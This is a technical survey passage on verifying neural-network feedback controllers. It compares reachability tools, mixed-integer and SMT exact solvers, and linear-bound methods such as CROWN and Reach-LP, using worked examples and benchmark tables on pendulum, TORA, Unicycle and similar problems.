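ReLU(−x) has the same formula with the sign of the first term reversed. When the controller subtracts one from the other, the quadratic terms cancel, leaving u = −0.5x with an error of at most r/16. The next state therefore lies within ±0.5625r.

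Sasaki and colleagues describe how CORA applies such sets to the network layer by layer. It handles ReLU, sigmoid and tanh neurons, and can automatically refine its approximation of individual neurons to tighten the result. CORA uses the same family of sets to analyze linear and nonlinear plant dynamics.

The expressions grow as the analysis proceeds. Each unstable neuron (a ReLU whose input can be positive or negative over the set) can add a symbol for its error, so the pendulum's 50 neurons could add as many as 1,000 symbols over 20 steps. Multiplying expressions creates more terms, since 50 symbols allow 1,275 different terms of degree two. A tool has to merge small terms into fewer, larger ones to keep the computation manageable, and each merge discards part of the relation.

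POLAR, another closed-loop tool, uses Taylor models for both the network and the dynamics. To carry a Taylor model through a neuron, a tool forms the weighted sum of the incoming polynomials, substitutes it into a polynomial approximation of the activation function, and adds the approximation error to the error interval. With the parabola above, one step of the example again gives ±0.5625r. In later steps, however, the errors of an ordinary Taylor model cannot cancel, because it stores them as plain intervals. With several state variables, these intervals form a box and are subject to the wrapping effect. A polynomial zonotope can instead keep the errors as symbols until it has to merge them.

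An early tool turned the network itself into a dynamical system. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, in *Verisig*, relied on the fact that the sigmoid solves a quadratic differential equation. If z is the neuron's input and s(t) is the sigmoid of t·z, then

s′ = z · s · (1 − s), with s(0) = 1/2.

Solving this equation from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the neuron's output. The network becomes a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete switches, and a reachability tool can analyse it together with the plant. The conversion is exact, but it depends on the activation function, and a ReLU does not satisfy this equation.

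### Sharing the verifier's representation

The shared representation in CORA, POLAR and Verisig comes from control engineering. Other tools instead express the plant in a form that network verifiers already use. OVERT and OvertPoly use mixed-integer constraints, and CLIPPER uses a computation graph.

CLIPPER's graph contains one copy of the controller and one copy of the enclosed dynamics for each time step, joined through the state. To bound a later state, the tool works backwards through the graph and collects the coefficients of the initial state. In the example, x affects the next state directly through the plant, with coefficient 1, and through the controller, with a negative coefficient that is near −0.5 if the tool chooses its slopes well. The tool adds the two coefficients before finding the largest and smallest values, so it captures most of the cancellation. This also works over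 many steps, because the graph can link the state at step 20 to the initial state without forming a box in between.

### Converting between two kinds of set

JuliaReach and NNV use different representations for the controller and the plant, and each has put the more detailed one on a different side.

JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. The user sets an error tolerance and the degree of the polynomials in time and in the state variables. At every control step, the tool converts the state to a zonotope and then converts the control input to a form the Taylor models can use. A zonotope can represent the linear terms of a polynomial exactly, but nonlinear terms must be replaced with new symbols that no longer vary with the original ones. In the example, the state is a single linear term, so converting it to a zonotope loses nothing. The next state lies within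 ±0.75r if the symbols in u still match those in x after the return to the plant. If the conversion kept only the range of u, the result would be ±1.5r again.

*NNV* (Johnson, 2020) describes a tool that uses star sets for the controller. A star set resembles a zonotope, but its symbols must also satisfy a list of linear constraints, so it can represent any bounded shape with flat sides, including half of a range that a ReLU has split. For an exact analysis, NNV splits the set wherever a neuron can be either active or inactive. In the example, this produces one set for negative x and one for positive x, each with u = −0.5x. If the plant is linear and the controller is piecewise linear, NNV can analyse the whole loop exactly.

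Exact splitting can produce a huge number of sets, so NNV also has an approximate method. In the usual approximation, the output y of a ReLU with input x between −r and r satisfies three constraints: y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5r. These describe a triangle that contains both branches of the ReLU. For the two neurons in the example, these constraints give the true range of ±0.5r for the next state without splitting. However, the tool has to solve a linear program for each end of the range, whereas for a zonotope it only adds up the absolute values of the coefficients.

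For nonlinear plants, NNV combines star sets with a zonotope-based analysis built on CORA. JuliaReach thus represents sets in more detail for nonlinear dynamics, while NNV does so for ReLU networks. JuliaReach probably has the advantage when most of the error comes from the plant, and NNV when most of it comes from the controller.

The table compares the methods on the example. The last column assumes that r starts at 1 and that the tool reduces the state to an interval after each step.

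| What the analysis keeps about the controller | Next state | After ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact output box | ±1.5r | ±58 |
| Zonotope | ±0.75r | ±0.056 |
| Polynomial of degree two with an error term | ±0.5625r | ±0.0032 |
| Star set with triangle constraints | ±0.5r | ±0.001 |
| Exact relation | ±0.5r | ±0.001 |

The large difference is between the box and the other methods, whose order could change with a different network or a nonlinear plant.

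### Separate tools that pass on linear bounds

Linear bounds offer a simpler way to keep the relation between x and u, because almost any plant analysis can use an affine function. CROWN-Reach gives the verifier only a box of states, but it gets linear bounds back and combines them symbolically with its Taylor models. If the bounds on u are two affine functions of x, their average is also affine, and an error interval can cover the gap on either side. Since the Taylor model expresses x as a polynomial in the initial state, substitution turns u into such a polynomial as well. The plant analysis can then cancel terms between x and u as it would with a shared representation.

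immrax's newer method asks the verifier for two bounds with the same slope K, so that u equals Kx plus a value from a fixed interval. It also linearises the plant around a central run. If that linear model has the form x′ = Ax + Bu, inserting the bounds gives x′ = (A + BK)x plus an error. The matrix A + BK already contains the controller's stabilising effect, which a box of torques would hide. For the example, bounds with slope −0.5 leave an error of 0.25r and give a next state within ±0.75r, the same range as the zonotope.

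These two tools show that a separate verifier can return more than a box. In the example, linear bounds with any of the usual slopes at least stop the range from growing. A user who wants to be able to swap parts should first check whether the verifier can return linear bounds or a set linked to its inputs.

### Exchangeable or shared?

Akinwande and colleagues call tools such as CORA and POLAR monolithic because these tools encode the network in the plant's representation. They call CROWN-Reach and immrax compositional because both analyse the network and the plant separately.

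The main argument for keeping the verifier separate is that research on network verification advances largely independently of control. The field has a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, and many of its verifiers compute bounds for large networks in parallel on graphics processors. A compositional tool can adopt such a verifier with little change to its plant analysis. CROWN-Reach, for example, can compute the network bounds on a graphics processor and the Taylor models on ordinary processors. *Interval reachability of nonlinear dynamical systems with neural network controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) likewise builds inclusion functions from an existing verifier's results. A monolithic tool can use only network analysis that its polynomials or zonotopes support, which Akinwande and colleagues see as its main drawback.

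Separation also benefits the plant analysis. Flow* had been developed for years as a tool for differential equations before anyone attached a neural network to it. *Sherlock*, an early demonstration, combined Flow* with a network tool also called Sherlock. Such combinations can cover the continuous motion between samples, which OVERT and CLIPPER leave out. A user whose specification concerns every instant may therefore have reason to keep the network verifier and plant analysis separate, even if a shared representation would give tighter sets.

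The argument for sharing one representation is that separate tools lose part of the relation between state and control input. Linear bounds preserve only the linear part. If the controller's response is strongly nonlinear, such as a sharp switch between two torques, a single pair of lines fits it poorly over a wide range of states. Polynomial sets can follow gentle curvature, and a mixed-integer encoding of a ReLU network captures the switch exactly.

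Sharing one representation also makes refinement more efficient. When a proof fails, the cause may be a loosely bounded neuron at step 3 or a loose enclosure of a product at step 12. CLIPPER has both in one graph, so it can split whichever seems to contribute more to the final error. In a compositional tool, the network's error appears only as a gap between two bounds. The tool usually divides the initial set, which tightens every part of the analysis but multiplies the number of runs.

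A shared representation does not by itself make a tool scale. Mixed-integer tools analyze the whole loop together, but according to Akinwande and colleagues they cannot handle large networks. CLIPPER's shared graph is meant to keep this joint analysis while using the faster methods of network verifiers.

Comparisons between tools usually change several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much a shared representation improves precision in practice. When Sidrane and colleagues compared OVERT with NNV, the tools differed in how they analyzed the network, handled the dynamics and linked time steps. They also had to add discrete-time support to NNV, which was designed for continuous time. A cleaner experiment would run one verifier on one plant and change only whether it passes on a box, linear bounds or the full graph.

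## What do exact solvers gain and cost?

A ReLU has two linear pieces, so a question about a ReLU network breaks into linear problems, one for each on-off pattern of its neurons. An exact solver searches these patterns and skips as many as it can. Its answer loses no precision inside the network, but the search can take hours, and the solver only works on networks made of linear pieces.

### A ReLU as linear constraints

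OVERTVerify and OvertPoly rely on a solver for mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs). A MILP minimises or maximises a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints, and some of the variables must be whole numbers.

Take a neuron with input z and output y = max(0, z), where z lies between a lower limit l < 0 and an upper limit h > 0. The encoding adds a binary variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

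y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ h·δ, y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ).

If δ = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z gives y = z. If δ = 0, the third becomes y ≤ 0, which gives y = 0. This is a big-M encoding, named after the large constant M that traditionally switches a constraint off, though here h and −l are used in place of M.

The solver first lets δ take any value between 0 and 1. The neuron's output can then lie anywhere in the triangle that NNV uses for its approximate analysis, whose upper edge is y = h(z − l)/(h − l). If the resulting bound is good enough, the search ends. Otherwise the solver picks a neuron and tries δ = 0 and δ = 1 separately.

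Suppose a controller computes u = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) for x between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that u never exceeds 0.6. The true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0.5. With both binaries relaxed, the first neuron can output up to 0.5x + 0.5, and the solver gets a maximum of 0.75, which is too high to prove the bound. It then splits on the first neuron's binary, δ. If δ = 0, x and u are both at most 0. If δ = 1, the first neuron outputs exactly x, and u is at most 0.5. Since u stays below 0.6 in both cases, the solver completes the proof without splitting the second neuron.

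The limits l and h affect the speed of this search but not its result. If the limits on the first neuron's input were loosened to −2 and 2, the relaxed maximum would be 1.25 instead of 0.75. Splitting would still bring it down to 0.5, but in a larger network looser limits can require many more splits.

### Neurons that need no binary

A neuron is stable if its input z cannot change sign, and the encoding then needs no binary variable. It uses y = z if l is at least 0, and y = 0 if h is at most 0. Interval arithmetic is often enough to find stable neurons in the first layer. For example, the pendulum's initial set has θ between 1 and 1.175 and ω between 0 and 0.2. Over this set, a neuron with input 2θ − ω − 1 receives values from 0.8 to 1.35, so it is always on. A neuron with input −θ + 2ω + 0.9 receives values from −0.275 to 0.3, so it still needs a binary variable.

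In deeper layers the ranges widen, and more neurons look unstable than are. Akinwande and colleagues measured this on TORA, a competition problem in which a swinging weight steadies a cart attached to a spring. The controller has three hidden layers of 100 neurons. With OVERTVerify's range method, 126 neurons needed a binary variable. With ranges from CROWN, the linear-bound method, only 53 did. The running time fell by 13%, and the volume of the reachable set stayed the same to four digits, as expected when only the ranges change.

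Without such savings, the number of binaries grows quickly. The Unicycle car model has a controller with 500 ReLUs and a horizon of 50 steps, so encoding the whole run at once takes up to 25,000 binaries for the network alone. Most are unnecessary in practice because the car starts from a box only a few hundredths wide. Akinwande and colleagues counted just five neurons that needed a binary. If that figure holds at every step, the full run needs about 250. A larger initial set would make more neurons unstable and could require many more binaries.

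### The same search as a logic problem

Reluplex and its successor Marabou are satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which decide whether a logical formula about numbers has a solution. For a ReLU with input z and output y, the formula requires that either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0.

Reluplex first satisfies the linear constraints while ignoring the ReLUs. The solution might give a neuron the input 0.3 and the output 0.1, which no ReLU would produce. The solver corrects one of the two values and adjusts the other variables to fit. It splits a neuron into its two cases only if repeated corrections fail, so many neurons never need a split.

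A MILP solver can also return the minimum or maximum of a state variable directly, whereas an SMT solver returns only yes or no, so finding such a limit takes repeated queries. Sidrane and colleagues' Reluplex prototype was slower than their MILP version, but Reluplex is an early SMT solver, so this comparison doesn't show which of today's tools are faster.

### What "exact" covers

The solver is exact only for the network and the enclosed dynamics it receives, so a counterexample may be spurious. At θ = 0.88 the sine is 0.77, but OVERT's two-segment upper bound allows 0.88. A solver searching for a violation can use that value, which makes the pendulum's next angular velocity 0.011 too high. Similar errors can occur at every step, and together they may carry the computed pendulum over a limit that the real one does not cross.

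A proof still holds for the original discrete-time system, but the user has to check any violation. Sidrane and colleagues suggest simulating the original equations from the state the solver found. If the simulation also violates the property, the counterexample is real. If it does not, the result is inconclusive, and the user can add more linear pieces to the enclosure or split the initial set.

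### How OVERTVerify questions the loop

OVERTVerify can compute reachable sets or check the specification directly. It computes a set by solving two optimisation problems per state variable, one for the smallest value and one for the largest. The direct check, called a feasibility query, adds the violation as a constraint and tests whether any run satisfies all the constraints.

The tool extends the feasibility query over the horizon one step at a time. At step i, it encloses the dynamics over a box that contains the current states and adds this enclosure to those from earlier steps. It then checks whether any run of i steps from the initial set ends in a violation. If none does, it computes the next box with a single concrete step. These boxes only set the ranges for the enclosures, so their looseness affects the result much less than it would in a purely concrete analysis.

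For the smaller pendulum controller in their experiments, with 50 neurons and 25 steps, the queries compare as follows:

| Query | What the solver works on | Most controller binaries in one problem |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete sets | One step at a time, each from a box | 50 |
| Symbolic set | All 25 steps at once | 1,250 |
| Hybrid | Symbolic blocks of 10, 10 and 5 steps, each starting from a box | 500 |
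| Feasibility | All steps up to the one being checked | 1,250 |

The hybrid query also computes concrete sets inside each block, to get the ranges for its enclosures. Its user chooses the block lengths.

A single reachable-set computation can answer several questions. In a car example, Sidrane and colleagues wanted to prove that the car reaches a goal region within ten steps. The computed sets never touched that region, which proved instead that no run reaches it in time. With feasibility queries, each question would have needed a separate problem.

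### The 2022 results

Sidrane and colleagues (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2022) ran experiments with four systems and nine controllers on a computer with 28 processor cores. The table gives the times for the hybrid query.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Steps | Time for reachable sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | two of 25 | 25 | 99 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | two of 50 | 25 | just under 12 min |
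| TORA | 4 | three of 25 | 15 | 232 s |
| TORA | 4 | three of 50 | 15 | hours |
| TORA | 4 | three of 100 | 15 | over 18 h |
| Car | 4 | one of 100, 200 or 300 | 10 | under 15 min |
| Cruise control | 6 | one of 3, three of 20 | 55 | under 15 min |

The number of neurons does not explain these times. The largest car controller and the largest TORA controller both have 300 neurons, but the car controller took minutes and the TORA controller took most of a day. The car controller has a single layer of neurons and fewer than 2,000 weights, whereas the TORA controller has over 20,000 weights. Each extra layer also loosens the ranges computed for neurons in later layers. The number of state variables had less influence. Cruise control took only 1.24 times as long as the larger pendulum controller, despite having three times as many variables and more than twice as many steps.

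For the largest TORA controller, the feasibility query took under 9 minutes instead of 18 hours, even though its last problem spans 15 steps and up to 4,500 binaries, while the hybrid query used blocks of five steps with at most 1,500. The feasibility query only has to rule out a violation. The cart starts at a displacement between 0.6 and 0.7 and must stay within 2, so a rough bound may be enough. To compute a reachable set, the solver must find the extreme values of every variable, including those the specification does not mention. Sidrane and colleagues suspect that the wide layers make these optimisation problems especially hard. They recommend the feasibility query to anyone who does not need the sets themselves.

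OVERTVerify was compared with two other tools on the smallest pendulum and TORA controllers, with a 12-hour limit. The first tool, NNV with approximate star sets, finished the pendulum problem in 483 seconds but could not prove the property. Its sets were up to three or four orders of magnitude wider than OVERTVerify's for the first 20 steps, and numerical errors appear to have corrupted them after that. On TORA, NNV was tracking nearly two million sets by the eighth step and ran out of time.

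The second tool was dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas, which can handle the sine without an enclosure. It timed out on the pendulum. On TORA it proved the property in about three and a half hours, while OVERTVerify's feasibility query took 79 seconds.

These results show the MILP approach's advantage over the alternatives of the time, but only on two small problems. Neither NNV nor OVERTVerify split the initial set, though doing so would have tightened the sets that both computed.

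### OvertPoly: a looser enclosure and an easier search

OvertPoly keeps the exact encoding of the controller and simplifies the enclosure of the dynamics. Akinwande and colleagues compared it on the same processor with OVERTVerify and a discrete-time version of CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes. They used concrete steps for the first three problems and symbolic blocks of ten steps for the Unicycle.

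| Problem | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 20 steps | 1.1 s | 0.7 s | 0.7 s |
| Cruise control, 50 steps | 12 s | 111 s | 4.8 s |
| TORA, 20 steps | 562 s | 984 s | not proved |
| Unicycle, 50 steps | 3,941 s | 16,348 s | crashed |

On the first three problems, OvertPoly's final sets were at most 4% larger in volume than OVERTVerify's, while CORA's were about 35 times larger on the pendulum and roughly 900 times larger on TORA. This comparison probably understates CORA's performance. In the later CLIPPER experiments, Akinwande and colleagues report that CORA solved TORA in 2 seconds and the Unicycle in 13, so its failures here may come from the settings or the version.

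Much of OvertPoly's speed comes from dropping every constraint that cannot affect the variable it is bounding. It identifies these constraints using a graph of which variables depend directly on which others. In the cruise control problem, each of the six state variables depends directly on only two or three others. Without the graph, cruise control took 186 seconds instead of 12, and the pendulum took 2.6 seconds instead of 1.1.

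Other changes to the encoding helped less reliably. When a neuron has several inputs, the relaxed big-M constraints are looser than the tightest possible linear relaxation. The tightest relaxation needs exponentially many constraints, but a tool can add some of them. Adding the first hundred cut the time for TORA from 520 to 305 seconds but raised the time for a 30-step Unicycle run from 1,949 to 2,285 seconds.

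OvertPoly also uses binary variables for the dynamics, normally one for each simplex of the enclosure. Numbering the simplices in binary code reduces 1,000 of these variables to 10. This saved about a third of the time on TORA and a sixth on the Unicycle, which suggests that the number of binary variables is not the main reason these problems are slow. Sidrane and colleagues had also found that extra linear pieces in the enclosure slowed their solver much less than extra neurons did.

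The way a network was trained can matter more than its size. Akinwande and colleagues trained new controllers to imitate a conventional one that plans ahead with an optimiser. They kept the layers of the competition networks and also tried half and twice as many neurons. The new TORA controller with 100 neurons per layer took OvertPoly 2 seconds, compared with 562 for the original of the same size. Doubling its neurons raised the time to only 3 seconds. For the Unicycle, the controller with 500 neurons was faster to analyse than the one with 250:

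| Neurons in the new Unicycle controller | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1,308 s | 9,294 s |
| 500 | 1,165 s | 4,782 s |
| 1,000 | 2,952 s | 13,927 s |

Faster analysis did not mean a better controller. For Unicycle, neither tool could prove that the car is in the goal region at the last step, because the final sets had volumes between 23 and 54, while the goal region has a volume of 0.035. With the original controller, OvertPoly's final set had a volume of about 0.000016.

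Sidrane and colleagues also tried to make the smallest TORA controller easier to verify by retraining it with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero. Computing the reachable sets then took significantly less time, but they did not study how the penalty affects the controller's performance.

### Working backwards from the target

The constraints in a MILP can be used to reason forward or backward in time. To find the states that lead into an unsafe set, a tool can require the next state to lie in that set and then solve for the smallest and largest current state. This avoids inverting the network, which is difficult because many inputs can produce the same output.

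Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, use this to shorten the forward analysis by dividing the horizon into a long forward part and a short backward part. For an avoid specification, the tool computes forward sets from the initial states and backward sets from the unsafe states. The system is safe if no forward set touches the unsafe set and the last forward set touches none of the backward sets.

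Here the backward sets must contain every state that may reach the unsafe set, so an over-approximation is sound. For a reach specification, the tool must instead under-approximate the set of states that are certain to reach the goal, and the last forward set must lie inside that under-approximation.

To compute the over-approximation, the solver searches a region for earlier states. A large region makes the enclosure of the dynamics loose, so FABRIC shrinks the region in rounds. It starts with the system's whole operating range, computes a box, and repeats the calculation with that box as the new region. It stops after ten rounds or when the volume shrinks by less than about 1%. The table compares FABRIC with HyBReach-MILP, from *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022), over five backward steps with the medium-sized controllers.

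| Problem | HyBReach-MILP | FABRIC, one round | FABRIC, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 1.1 s, volume 0.14 | 2.6 s, volume 0.16 | 5.2 s, volume 0.041 |
| Unicycle | 4,981 s, volume 1,700 | 55 s, volume 151 | 125 s, volume 42 |
| Attitude control | 1,903 s, volume 373,000 | 91 s, volume 25,700 | 1,060 s, volume 125 |

Attitude control is the rigid-body problem with six state variables. The large differences on the harder problems come partly from the limit of 900 seconds per solver call. A MILP solver always has a proven bound on the optimum, which tightens as the search continues. If time runs out, the tool can use the current bound, which is sound but loose. HyBReach-MILP has the more precise enclosure, but it often ran out of time before it could benefit from that precision.

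Under-approximation is harder. CRISP, the method that usually worked best, samples states from the backward over-approximation and keeps those it can show end up in the goal. It fits a large box among them, then runs a forward analysis of the whole box to certify it. On TORA, an earlier tool, BURNS, found sets about 1.2 to 1.7 times as large as CRISP's, but it took longer and its sets had no such certificate. CRISP also found usable sets for the Unicycle and attitude control, where BURNS found none, though attitude control took CRISP about an hour and a half.

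The combined method helped only on some problems. The times below are again for the medium-sized controllers, and the forward-only tool is OvertPoly's algorithm.

| Problem (forward + backward steps) | Forward only | FABRIC, avoid | FABRIC, reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA (15 + 5) | 2.2 s | 6.6 s | 10.1 s |
| Unicycle (47 + 3) | 1,158 s | 260 s | 261 s |
| Attitude control (8 + 2) | 5,823 s | 3,459 s | 7,350 s |

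One forward run can check both specifications, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each. In tests by Akinwande and colleagues, FABRIC's two runs together were still 2.2 to 3.7 times faster than the forward analysis on the Unicycle, depending on the controller, but took about twice as long on attitude control.

For Unicycle, the backward part replaces only the last three of the 50 steps. If the forward-only run used five blocks of ten steps, as in the OvertPoly experiments, those three steps took over three quarters of its time. By then the sets are wide, more neurons may be unstable, and each extra step in a symbolic block makes the problem harder to solve.

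### Sigmoid and tanh controllers

Because sigmoid and tanh are curved, no finite set of MILP constraints reproduces them exactly. According to the CLIPPER paper by Akinwande and colleagues, this restriction is the main reason OVERTVerify and OvertPoly support only four of the 12 problems in the 2025 competition.

OVERT can enclose these functions as it does the sine in the dynamics. Sidrane and colleagues tried this on a pendulum controller with one hidden layer of 25 tanh neurons, and after 20 steps the computed sets were still close to the simulated runs. They do not expect the method to scale as well as it does for ReLU networks. Their example tanh enclosure has two segments on each side of zero, and its two bounds together contain 16 max and min operations. If each operation takes one binary variable, 25 neurons need up to 400 per step, compared with 25 for ReLUs. Knowing the range of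 each neuron's input can remove many of these variables, but a tanh neuron never becomes exactly linear as a stable ReLU does.

The solver would then be exact only for an enclosure of the network, so a counterexample could come from approximation error in either the controller or the plant. Adding segments would reduce the controller's approximation error but would require more binary variables.

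The competition controller for the attitude control problem uses sigmoids, but Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a ReLU network they trained with the same number of layers. This is reasonable for comparing tools, or for a designer who can still choose the controller, but a proof about the new network does not apply to the original.

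## What do linear bounds gain and cost?

A verifier based on linear bounds makes a fixed number of passes through the network instead of searching through on-off patterns. It returns two affine functions of the state, one below the controller's output and one above it. This takes far less time than an exact solver on a hard problem, and it works for sigmoid and tanh controllers as well as ReLU ones. However, the bounds are looser than an exact solver's. How much that matters in a closed loop depends on how the tool chooses the slopes of the two functions and combines the functions with the plant.

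### Interval propagation

The fastest method keeps one interval per neuron. If the vector c holds the midpoints of a layer's input intervals and d holds their half-widths, then the weighted sums lie within |W|d of Wc + b, where b is the bias and |W| contains the absolute values of the weights W. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never decrease, so applying the activation function to both ends of each interval gives the intervals for the next layer. This takes about as much computation as evaluating the network twice.

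The bounds get looser from layer to layer. In the earlier example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1, the method gives an upper bound of 2 instead of 1. Suppose a neuron in the second layer receives this sum minus 1.2. The neuron is always off, because its true input never exceeds −0.2. But the method computes an input range of −1.2 to 0.8, so it treats the neuron as unstable and adds further error to the next layer.

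### CROWN: two lines for every neuron

CROWN, the method of Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, bounds each neuron by two lines instead of two numbers. For an unstable ReLU whose input z lies between l < 0 and h > 0, the lines are

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line is the top edge of the triangle that a mixed-integer solver uses before it splits a neuron. The triangle has two lower edges, y = 0 and y = z, and CROWN replaces them with a single line of slope α through the origin. The usual rule sets α = 1 if h ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the upper and lower lines. Stable neurons need no relaxation.

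CROWN then works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. To get an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with its upper line if the neuron's weight is positive and with its lower line if the weight is negative. The result is an affine function of those neurons' inputs, which are weighted sums of the layer before. CROWN substitutes these sums, collects the coefficients and repeats until only the network's inputs remain. The largest value over a box is found by setting each input to its upper end if its coefficient is positive and to its lower end if it is negative.

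In the example above, the upper lines are 0.5x + 0.5 for ReLU(x) and −0.5x + 0.5 for ReLU(−x). The x terms cancel when CROWN adds them, which leaves the exact upper bound of 1. The second-layer neuron is then provably off, so CROWN can set its output to zero.

CROWN can find each neuron's limits l and h by repeating this backward computation from that neuron, as Li and colleagues recommend for any node of a computation graph. The computation goes back through two layers for neurons in the third hidden layer and three for those in the fourth, so the total work grows roughly with the square of the depth. A single backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. For the pendulum's controller, bounding every neuron and then the output takes on the order of ten times the arithmetic of one evaluation.

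Zhang and colleagues used CROWN to bound networks with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. They contrast this with Reluplex, which can take several hours on a network with 300 neurons. Reluplex solves a harder problem, since it finds the smallest input change that alters a classifier's decision, while CROWN only proves that no change below a certain size alters it.

CROWN treats sigmoid and tanh in the same way, using a chord and a tangent wherever the curve bends only one way. If the curve changes from bending upwards to bending downwards within the range, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and is tangent to it at a point further right, or is the chord if the range contains no such point. For tanh, the upper and lower lines are 0.11 apart between −1 and 1, and 0.65 apart between −3 and 3. For a ReLU, the average gaps over the same ranges are 0.5 and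 1.5, so smooth controllers are, if anything, easier to bound with lines, although they are awkward for exact solvers.

### Adjustable slopes

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so a verifier can tune the slopes without risking soundness. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this by gradient steps, in a method called α-CROWN.

The controller u = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) from the discussion of exact solvers shows the effect. For x between −1 and 1, the second neuron's input lies between −1.5 and 0.5. If α is that neuron's lower slope, CROWN's upper bound is

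u ≤ (0.5 − 2α)x + 0.5 + α.

| Method | Proven maximum of u |
|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 1 |
| CROWN with the usual rule (α = 0) | 1 |
| α-CROWN (α = 0.25) | 0.75 |
| Linear program over the triangles | 0.75 |
| Exact | 0.5 |

At α = 0.25 the coefficient of x vanishes and the bound reaches its best value. A steeper slope makes the bound worse again, and at α = 1 it is 3.

The best slopes always give the same bound as the linear program when both use the same limits on every neuron, a result that Xu and colleagues take from earlier work. α-CROWN can also give a tighter bound than the linear program, because its slopes tighten the limits on neurons in later layers, which the linear program treats as fixed. But neither method can tighten the bound from 0.75 to 0.5 in this example without splitting a neuron. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded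 Data Parallelism* (2026) therefore classes interval propagation, CROWN and α-CROWN as incomplete.

Each gradient step repeats the bound computation and differentiates it, so 20 steps take well over 20 times as much computation as plain CROWN. Graphics processors greatly reduce the extra running time, because the passes are mostly matrix products and many boxes can be processed together. According to Li and colleagues, a single processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. Xu and colleagues replaced the linear programs in a branch-and-bound search with this method and found it about 30 times faster than a basic version that kept them. A successor, *Beta-CROWN* (2021), adds variables for the splits, and tuning those helped more than tuning α.

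Controllers in closed-loop benchmarks are small enough that memory is rarely a concern. For them, a graphics processor helps mainly because the tool can split the initial set into many boxes and bound the network over all of them in one batch.

### Which bound should the slopes minimise?

In a closed loop, the tightest bound on the controller's output may give a poor bound on the next state. Take the earlier example again, where x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), x lies between −r and r, and

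u = −0.5 · ReLU(x) + 0.5 · ReLU(−x).

With the same lower slope α for both neurons, CROWN gives

u ≤ −(0.25 + 0.5α)x + 0.25r.

This is largest at x = −r, where it equals (0.5 + 0.5α)r. By symmetry, the same number bounds −u. For the next state, the tool adds x before looking for the maximum:

x + u ≤ (0.75 − 0.5α)x + 0.25r.

The coefficient of x is now positive, so the maximum is at x = r, where it equals (1 − 0.5α)r.

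| α | Bound on the size of u | Bound on the size of the next state | After ten steps from r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5r (exact) | r | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75r | 0.75r | 0.056 |
| 1 | r | 0.5r (exact) | 0.001 |

A verifier that tunes α for the controller's output gets α = 0 and the exact output range, but the state set computed with those lines never shrinks. With α = 1, the bound on the output is twice as large as necessary, but the excess occurs at x = −r, where the state is far from its upper limit. The upper line is exact at x = r, where the next state is largest.

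The usual area rule can also pick the wrong slope. If x lies between −1 and 0.9, the rule sets α = 0 for ReLU(x) and α = 1 for ReLU(−x). The computed range for the next state is then −0.5 to 0.9, whereas the true range is −0.5 to 0.45. The lower end is exact, but the upper end is still 0.9, the same as for x, even though the problem is almost symmetric about zero.

The slopes should therefore minimise the bound on the next state. A tool can do this by giving the verifier the whole expression x + u as one computation graph. Li and colleagues' first worked example has this form, with a next state of x + 0.1·N(x), where N is a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. For the pendulum, the corresponding expression is ω + 0.1 sin θ + 0.4u, and its upper and lower bounds may need different slopes. If the graph covers several time steps, it is better to minimise the bound on the final state.

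### Linear plants

A linear plant, x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + c, needs no relaxation of its own. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi et al., 2021) introduced Reach-LP for such plants. To bound how far the next state can extend in a direction a, Reach-LP replaces each control input in a · x(k+1) with CROWN's linear upper bound if the input's coefficient is positive, and with the lower bound if it is negative. The result is an affine function of the current state. Its maximum over a box has a closed formula, and a linear program finds the maximum over other polytopes.

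The directions need not follow the coordinate axes. Adding directions gives the bounding set more sides, so it can follow a rotating set more closely, which reduces the wrapping effect. Each added direction requires one more maximisation. Everett and colleagues allow for sensor noise by computing the lines over a slightly larger box of measurements. Everett notes that two extra ReLUs at the end of the network can represent limits on the control input.

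Everett tested the method on a double integrator, a point mass whose acceleration the controller sets. The controller has two hidden layers of five ReLUs each. The error in the table is the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around sampled states, minus one.

| Method | Network and plant | Time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL-CROWN | separate | 0.023 s | 654,556 |
| CL-SG-IBP (intervals with guided splitting) | separate | 0.888 s | 70,218 |
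| Reach-LP | together | 0.017 s | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, 16 parts | together | 0.263 s | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | together | 42.57 s | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 parts | together | 670.26 s | 12 |

CL-CROWN and Reach-LP both relax the network with CROWN, but CL-CROWN reduces the result to a range of control inputs, while Reach-LP keeps the linear bounds. Reach-LP's error is about 400 times smaller, and it takes slightly less time. The comparison nearly isolates the effect of passing on only a range, and the loss of precision is large even with ten neurons and two state variables.

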